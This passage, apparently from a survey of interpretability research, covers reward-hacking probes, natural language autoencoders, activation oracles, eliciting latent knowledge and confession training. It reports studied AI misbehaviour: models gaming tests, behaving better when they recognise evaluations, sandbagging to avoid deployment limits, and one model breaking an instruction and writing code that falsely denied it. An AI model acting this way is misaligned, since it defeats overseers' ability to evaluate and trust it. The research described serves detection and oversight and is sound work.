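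A simpler tool had worked well at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. Anthropic's researchers built a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognized a test. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

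Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team had historically tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Another was a run of incidents, including attacks by models on real computer systems, in which investigators needed to find out why the models had acted as they did.

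The new programme still includes explaining decisions, but an explanation now only has to be good enough to answer a particular question about a particular incident.

### Detecting cheating

A recent project by Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, illustrates what this approach can achieve. *Models know when they're reward hacking*, published in September 2026, reported on three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) doing tasks from three common tests of AI agents. Reward hacking occurred in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test. For example, some models reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves.

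The researchers found an internal signal for this behaviour using simple, artificial examples of code. As with the refusal direction, they averaged the activations for each of two contrasting sets of examples and subtracted one average from the other. They then searched internet text for passages that activated this direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well in speed tests rather than to be fast. Another described a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the images. Neither passage is the kind of code used to find the direction, so the direction appears to represent something like gaming a measure in general.

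Probes based on this signal detected cases that another language model missed when it read the chain of thought, and they worked on data quite unlike the examples used to build them. They also need little enough computation to run while a model is working, which could let a developer pause an attempt in progress or find faulty tasks that encourage cheating.

But an alarm from the probe doesn't explain why the model decided to cheat. The task may have been impossible, the instructions may have been ambiguous, or training may have rewarded the same trick. The signal might be similar in all three cases. Researchers also can't tell from the signal whether the model would have solved the task honestly with more time, which is the kind of question they could answer with the courier's equation. To explain the decision, they would have to find out what activated the signal, and then check whether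 suppressing it changed what the model did.

A developer deciding whether to stop a training run may only need to know that the model is cheating, but someone trying to prevent future cheating needs to know what caused it.

### The case for full accounts

Simple tools work best when researchers already know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that finding the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that graphs help because they require fewer guesses in advance. A probe can easily test whether a model estimates a sum as "near 92", but few people would have thought to test for that without the graph.

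A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful even after developing them, let alone before. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that competing on practical tasks favours whatever improves the score, whether or not it improves understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that the more ambitious research might succeed with time, but they regard it as one bet among several and think it should also have to show results on practical tasks.

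Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the most optimistic recent argument, that networks were never as hard to interpret as they looked and that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, using better tools, is that about 90% of neuron responses have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. The paper attributes most of the apparent muddle to neurons that also began responding to related things. For example, one that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

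If this holds up, researchers could study the model itself instead of a replacement that might work differently. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, finds that neurons are sparsely active and that short descriptions can predict when they respond. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. testingthewaters also points out that the field set out to anticipate problems in situations nobody has seen yet. A small average error on ordinary text is weak evidence about such situations, since the activations that matter in a rare case may be among those removed.

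Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how the neurons interact to produce an answer. The features labeled "near 92" and "ends in 5" are easy to understand separately, but researchers had to trace the connections between them and run a test on the original model to find out how Claude adds.

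## Can internal states be translated into sentences?

Probes, J-space readouts and attribution graphs produce labels, word lists and diagrams that someone still has to interpret. A newer approach trains a language model to take an activation as input and write about it in ordinary English. An activation oracle answers questions about the activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes it without being asked a question. Either could reveal causes that a model's own explanation leaves out. But both produce fluent text from a language model, so their output needs the same checks as a self-explanation.

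### Questions about an activation

An activation oracle begins as a copy of the model under study. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on prompts such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first two question marks holds the place of an activation $v$ from the studied model. After the oracle's second layer, they add $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at that position, rescaled to the same size:

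$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The rest is ordinary training on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples come from conversations in which the model was told to adopt a persona, such as a pirate's, and the oracle answers questions about the model's tone or character. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third kind, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, so any text can supply training data.

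The tests were quite unlike the training. In one, the oracle received activations from models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had never received activations from a retrained model before. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability tool.

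An oracle's weakness is that the question can suggest an answer. Suppose someone asks whether an applicant's religion made a model approve a loan. The oracle could write a sensible reply from the question alone, even if it can read nothing about religion in the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a question could shift the tested oracles' scores by about 10%. Asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

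*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an oracle that made up numbers when asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem, regardless of the problem. It was also barely better than chance at predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B, with an AUC of 0.55 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation).

### From activation to text and back

An NLA describes an activation without being given a question about it, and its description can be scored. It consists of two more copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. If it comes close, the passages must have contained information about that activation. Because the score comes from comparing the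 two activations, researchers can train an NLA without knowing the correct description of any activation.

A verbalizer that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

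Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several texts $z$ for each activation $h$, and the ones that lead to better reconstructions get higher rewards. The reconstructor keeps learning too, so both work to reduce the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from the text. Nothing in this loss requires readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. A penalty therefore keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start.

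The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If activations differ from the average by 0.5 and from their reconstructions by 0.15, in mean squared distance, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the average would score 0. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even a good NLA therefore loses a fifth or more of the variation, and the lost part could include the cause that someone is looking for.

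The two copies might also have developed a private code, hiding information in word choice or punctuation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Russian replies, a rigged tool and a rhyme

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. NLA texts described the user as a Russian speaker well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original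 language.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account. It showed that components for "ends with 91" were active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The NLA texts also mentioned deception, but only when the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

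The researchers also used an NLA to change what a model wrote. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, so they edited it, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to convert the original and edited texts into activations, then added the difference between them to the model's real activation at the line break.

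When they added enough of it, the model stopped using "rabbit" and ended one of its new lines with "a ferocious mouse". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and added the resulting difference to the activation, which made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it probably changed something the model used to choose its answer. But the setting was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't appear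 reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in the blackmail test partly because it recognized that it was being tested. In a similar test, Opus 4.6 also didn't blackmail anyone. Its reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA text contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if another model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 resulting texts. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, this happened in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1%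 in real conversations.

Because one match in 50 is enough for a response to count as aware, a grading model that wrongly flagged just one text in 1,000 would make about 5% of responses count as aware. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are rarer, at least on ordinary text. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

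Nobody can observe a model's suspicion directly, so the researchers checked their measure by changing conditions that should affect that suspicion. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic reduced the measured awareness or left it unchanged. Measured awareness rose when they added to the model's activations a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted that direction. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but a reading of 26% doesn't mean the model put the chance of a test at 26%.

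### Auditing a misaligned model

The researchers also tried NLAs on the chocolate-recommending model that Anthropic had trained to exploit reward-model biases. A Claude agent acting as auditor had to find the single motive behind the model's many odd habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

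In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found NLA texts that linked this to known biases of reward models. The choice of layer made a large difference. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only individual habits.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about these biases from the same training documents. Some of its text may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation it was reading. This matters little for auditing what the model has learned, but more for explaining why the model put chocolate in this particular recipe.

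### Invented details

NLA texts contain many false statements. One of the texts about the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details. For example, an NLA given a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading NLA texts for themes and repetition. In their Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

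In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that as reconstruction improved in three open models, the texts became more useful for answering questions about the source but contained more unsupported claims and writing errors. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, over 75% of claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a reader with only the NLA text could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96% of the time.

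A text can be this useful and this unreliable because a false claim may still help the reconstructor. One source gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA text gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they indicate that the passage gives somebody's real name, and perhaps roughly how that name ends.

Lek and colleagues also found that the usual loss doesn't reward some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the text correctly describes it as horizontal. Left and right average to zero, so a reconstructor that must give one direction does no better, on average, than without the text. In the researchers' alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up",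 the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right", so the verbalizer is rewarded for including it.

Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for a Qwen model, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus, a Swiss model. The texts remained about as useful, but most claims were still unsupported. The language models used as judges checked the claims only against the source text, so the figures don't measure how often claims about a model's reasoning are false.

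### Identifying a state without describing it

The main objection to NLAs would apply even if they never misquoted a source. Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. In their example, a text says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without making the reconstruction much worse.

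Similarly, an NLA text for a loan application might mention the applicant's minority religion and add that the model favours approval because of it. The mention of religion would help identify the activation whether or not the causal claim was true.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from NLA texts, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, which is some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. But they tested only claims about the source text. Removing false claims on a related subject also hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated false claims, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if reconstruction depends on claims being close rather than correct.

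The rhyme and reward experiments are harder to dismiss because changing a few words in the text produced an activation that changed the model's output in the expected direction. The words therefore did more than identify the original activation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change in the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score, established this. They also think the reward experiment doesn't prove that the original activation was a belief about rewards, because the added difference might have acted like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty.

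They are right about the score. But whether "belief" is the correct word may not matter much for explaining the even number. If changing how the model represents the reward changes its answer, the reward is a good candidate for the cause.

The objection is most serious for claims with no independent check. The experiments on unspoken suspicion show that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but it could be a representation of artificial-looking prompts rather than a suspicion of being tested. Researchers could try to separate the two with real requests that look artificial. In another example, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line of code declaring that it hadn't. NLA texts described the line as a way to mislead a grader. That description is plausible, but a reader could have guessed it from the code.

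Šekrst and Geld suggest using the reconstructor to test such claims. In the loan example, researchers could change "favours approval" to "favours rejection" and compare the two reconstructed activations. If they hardly differ, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the claim. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether it approves fewer loans. A negative result would be ambiguous, since even the rhyme edit failed about half the time.

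### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a simulatability test, which measured how much activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders each helped an observer predict a model's behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made it in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names were the main cause.

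The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims, each saying that a particular edit would change Gemma's behaviour. About half were true. Another language model estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The scores are AUCs for these estimates.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
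|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More tool calls didn't help Opus, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts didn't help either.

The NLA texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit causal statement for only three, or 0.6%. In one case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" because it was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA texts discussed famous streamers, which led the predictor to the wrong conclusion. Without the texts, the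 predictor had identified the default setting and predicted correctly.

This supports Šekrst and Geld's objection, because the texts identified the factors in a decision without explaining how they combined. It also makes the earlier case studies less impressive. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA research, including the Russian replies and the rigged tool, to two older Claude models. Both models had finished training before that research came out, and the descriptions left out the causes. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

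However, the test suited a predictor that had only the conversation, because the cause was always somewhere in the prompt. The NLA did help in the audit, where the hidden motive wasn't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also prohibited changing activations, since this would come close to running the experiment itself. That excluded the kind of editing that produced the best evidence for NLAs. A sensible conclusion is that NLA texts can suggest what a model has represented, but that reading them is a poor substitute for changing the prompt when the prompt can be changed.

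### Knowledge that a model can't report

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for cases where an NLA reveals more than a model can report for itself. In tests published in November 2026, they asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They tried 32 wordings and gave the model either the document or NLA texts from a few points in it. With almost every wording, Qwen did better with the NLA texts than with the document.

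So Qwen's activations contained information about these authors that the model couldn't use when asked, which is the problem behind the second of the five conditions. The NLA's advantage may not carry over to stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, which left less for an NLA to add.

Another of their tests is closer to explaining a decision. It used the black-square hint to mark a wrong option in the final question. The NLA texts had to show whether the square had caused Qwen's wrong answer or Qwen would have made the same mistake without it. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, which would also explain the results with CHIVE.

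Several of their changes did help elsewhere. They gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier in the text, and ended training with a short round in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the texts considerably more accurate. Applying the same reward throughout training was less successful, because it reduced false claims mainly by making the texts vague.

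Longer training also made NLAs worse at some tasks. All the scores improved at first, but those for a book's period and for mathematical reasoning later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. This is probably because a verbalizer has limited space and fills it with whatever helps the reconstructor most. A quotation from the source may help the reconstructor more than a note on how the model is solving a problem.

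The decline in mathematics is a concern because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In that test, Qwen had to answer problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the NLA texts mentioned a method that could have produced the answer. Texts from current open-weight NLAs often contain hints of a method but seldom a coherent series of steps.

A plausible method may not be the one the model used, either. A verbalizer that recovers the problem and the answer from an activation could supply the textbook method itself, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked how it had added 36 and 59, and a judge looking for a plausible method would accept it.

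## Can models be trained to give their real reasons?

Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a judge who accepts any plausible method may teach a model only to write plausible methods. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a general version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They asked how to train a system to report something that it knows but its trainers can't see.

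### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an automated vault that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

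To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The trainers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder cases.

Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

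| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

People can't label the last case correctly, so the training data contains only cases like the other two. If $s_i$ is the predictor's internal state in case $i$ and $y_i$ is the answer a person gave, training looks for a reporter $R$ that minimizes

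$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(R(s_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Both reporters give $R(s_i) = y_i$ on every training case, so their losses are equal and nothing in the loss favours the honest one. Labelling mistakes make matters worse. If the video fools people in 10 of 1,000 training cases, the translator gets 10 answers marked wrong and the simulator gets none.

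A model that explains loan decisions could learn the same habit. If people reward the explanations they believe, the model does well by citing debt whenever a reader would expect debt to be the reason. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited their problem to plain facts about the outside world, some of which people can check, but nobody can check a model's reasons just by reading them, even in easy cases.

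### Remedies and counterexamples

ARC studies the problem as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would still produce a dishonest reporter.

| Proposed remedy | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have people tamper with the vault and label those cases themselves | They know about tricks that a viewer would miss | The reporter imitates a better viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of |
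| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | People can then label harder cases | The predictor may know things that would cost too much to discover in a form people understand |
| Penalize complicated reporters | Imitating a person takes a whole model of human beliefs | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complicated still |
| Penalize slow reporters | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Human reasoning about the training cases may be quick to imitate |
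| Penalize answers that don't fit together across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | The reporter learns to look consistent to people |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | True answers should be useful | The reporter hides useful information in its choice of words |

Another remedy relies on the order of the predictor's computations. The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator needs only the diamond's location. Trainers could therefore penalize a reporter for reading late results. But suppose a thief has already rigged the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point, viewers will certainly think the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter that predicts what viewers will believe can then answer earlier than an honest one, so the penalty can favor the wrong reporter.

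In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest in which a popular idea was to reward answers that help another AI system. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, but ARC had a counterexample for each main family of proposals. Some of these counterexamples required additional pessimistic assumptions, and ARC awarded prizes to proposals that forced it to make those assumptions.

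These counterexamples show that no proposed method is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that real models usually become human simulators. Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that a method could work even in the worst case. Researchers who want explanations of decisions also have an advantage over the vault's owner, because they can change the input and run the decision again, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

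### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues turned such reruns into a reward. In one example, a model has to say why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If it first answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers insert the word "secretly", it gets a reward of 1 for mentioning that word in its explanation of the new answer and 0 for leaving it out. If the answer stays the same, the model gets 1 for leaving the word out and 0 for mentioning it.

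The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B this way, on data in which half of the insertions changed the answer. The correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. A model would score about 0.54 if it mentioned 77% of the inserted words that changed its answer and 23% of those that didn't.

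Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. The models became good at this, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. But when asked to explain their decisions, they still often gave generic reasons without mentioning the word.

The reward-based training carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to new kinds of influence. Some insertions were single words, and others were opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Training only on single words carried over to opinions for Llama, which scored 0.178 on them, but not for Qwen. Training on opinions didn't help either model with single words. For models trained and tested on opinions, the paper gives the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both training methods, so one pair may be a copying error.

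Trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, although they didn't copy more of the prompt to be safe. The labels raise a more serious doubt, because the researchers worked out which insertions mattered only once, before training. If training changed the model's decisions so that they matched the old labels more often, this could account for part of the higher score. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure this change.

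*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests what happens when the explanations used to train a model no longer match its behaviour. It trains a model on explanations of its original behaviour, then compares the model's new explanations with both its original and its current behaviour. The new explanations can fit the current behaviour better, even though the training examples described the original. This is encouraging, because if the model had only memorized facts about its original behaviour, its explanations would fit that behaviour better.

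### Learning from experiments on the network

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers for training explainers. In one task, they replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of", and trained an explainer to predict whether the model's answer would change and what it would become. In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right for Qwen3-8B.

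| Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, when it actually changed the answer in about half. The trained Qwen also did much better than Llama trained on the same facts, which suggests that it had some access to how Qwen works. But it might have made its predictions by working out its own answer to the question without the hint, which wouldn't reveal how the hint had its effect.

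The third task was to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues trained explainers on components from sparse autoencoders, then tested them on whole activations, which the training hadn't included. Llama's descriptions scored 50 out of 100 for predicting where such directions would be active. Qwen's scored 21, and copying the description of the most similar training component scored 39. So the skill carried over imperfectly to a new kind of input.

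However, an older model, Llama 3 8B, described Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B described itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse at describing its whole activations. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model being described, as a model naturally does when it describes itself. Even then, the explainer is a retrained copy that describes the model as it was before retraining. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking such reports against more rigorous experiments when the stakes are high.

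Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a similar task, in which a model saw its own earlier conversation and predicted whether an edit would have changed its response. They warn that a much more capable model designed the edits. The trained models might therefore have improved by learning that model's general judgement about which edits matter, without gaining better access to their own states.

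### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need a known cause or a correct report, which few real tasks provide. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answered as usual. OpenAI then asked it, in a further message, for a confession that listed what the answer should have achieved, assessed whether it had done so, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty. This score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model could be rewarded both for an answer that cheated and for admitting it.

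Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect confession training to produce honesty even when the judge is fallible. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance. Training will then favour the trick. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But admitting the trick is easy, and the model can point to the line of code that proves it. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than 50% of the time, the model earns more reward by admitting the trick than by lying about it.

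One of OpenAI's experiments supports this. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that counted badly judged the letter. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

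The trained model also confessed in tests that differed from its training and that OpenAI had designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and similar behaviour. On average, it broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke the rules. If it had done so in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left about 22% of its violations unconfessed ($0.044/0.20$). OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confess to confusion about the instructions or to mistakes the model hadn't detected.

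A newer training run made admissions clearer in most tests, but apparently not in one for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The instructions said that developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't give the reason, which was to stay under the limit.

This fits how the method works, since a confession mainly covers whether an answer followed the instructions. When Barak and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell that a hint had influenced an answer, confessions were often less useful than the chain of thought. Confessions did work when the model had written no chain of thought, which may matter more as models write down less of their reasoning.

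Training a model to report honestly could make its main answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights and switches them off while the model does its ordinary work, so the training can't change that work. It also cites an experiment in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes became more likely to admit hidden objectives.

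### Changing the model that needs explaining

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) starts from natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns activations into text and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activations. In a small artificial test world, every pair of models trained in the standard way developed a private code, using false words that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. ARC had described a similar failure as a hypothetical counterexample.

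Dingeto's remedy was to change the model whose activations the others were reading. During training, small added predictors had to recover chosen facts from its activations, such as which of a list of words had appeared in the text. With $w$ setting the weight of this extra task, the model minimized

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen facts}}.$$

The facts came from the text, so nobody had to judge an explanation. In the artificial world, newly trained autoencoders then output the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The model's next-token predictions became only very slightly worse.

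In Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, an autoencoder stated context words correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the treatment. When another program altered true explanations to make them false while keeping the reconstruction score high, a new probe still separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on the untreated model.

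The benefit did not extend to words outside the chosen list, so a lender who used this method for religion would learn nothing extra about postcodes. The training also guarantees only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held this information, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

### Training reflections that nobody asks for

The J-space, the part of a model's activations that it can readily put into words, also affects some of its unspoken reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that changing what a model would say about a situation might therefore change how it acts in that situation. They call the method based on this idea counterfactual reflection training.

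The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random point in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good reflection, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles from the training examples and trained the model only to write the reflection. None of the training rewarded better behaviour in the task, and no test asked the model to reflect.

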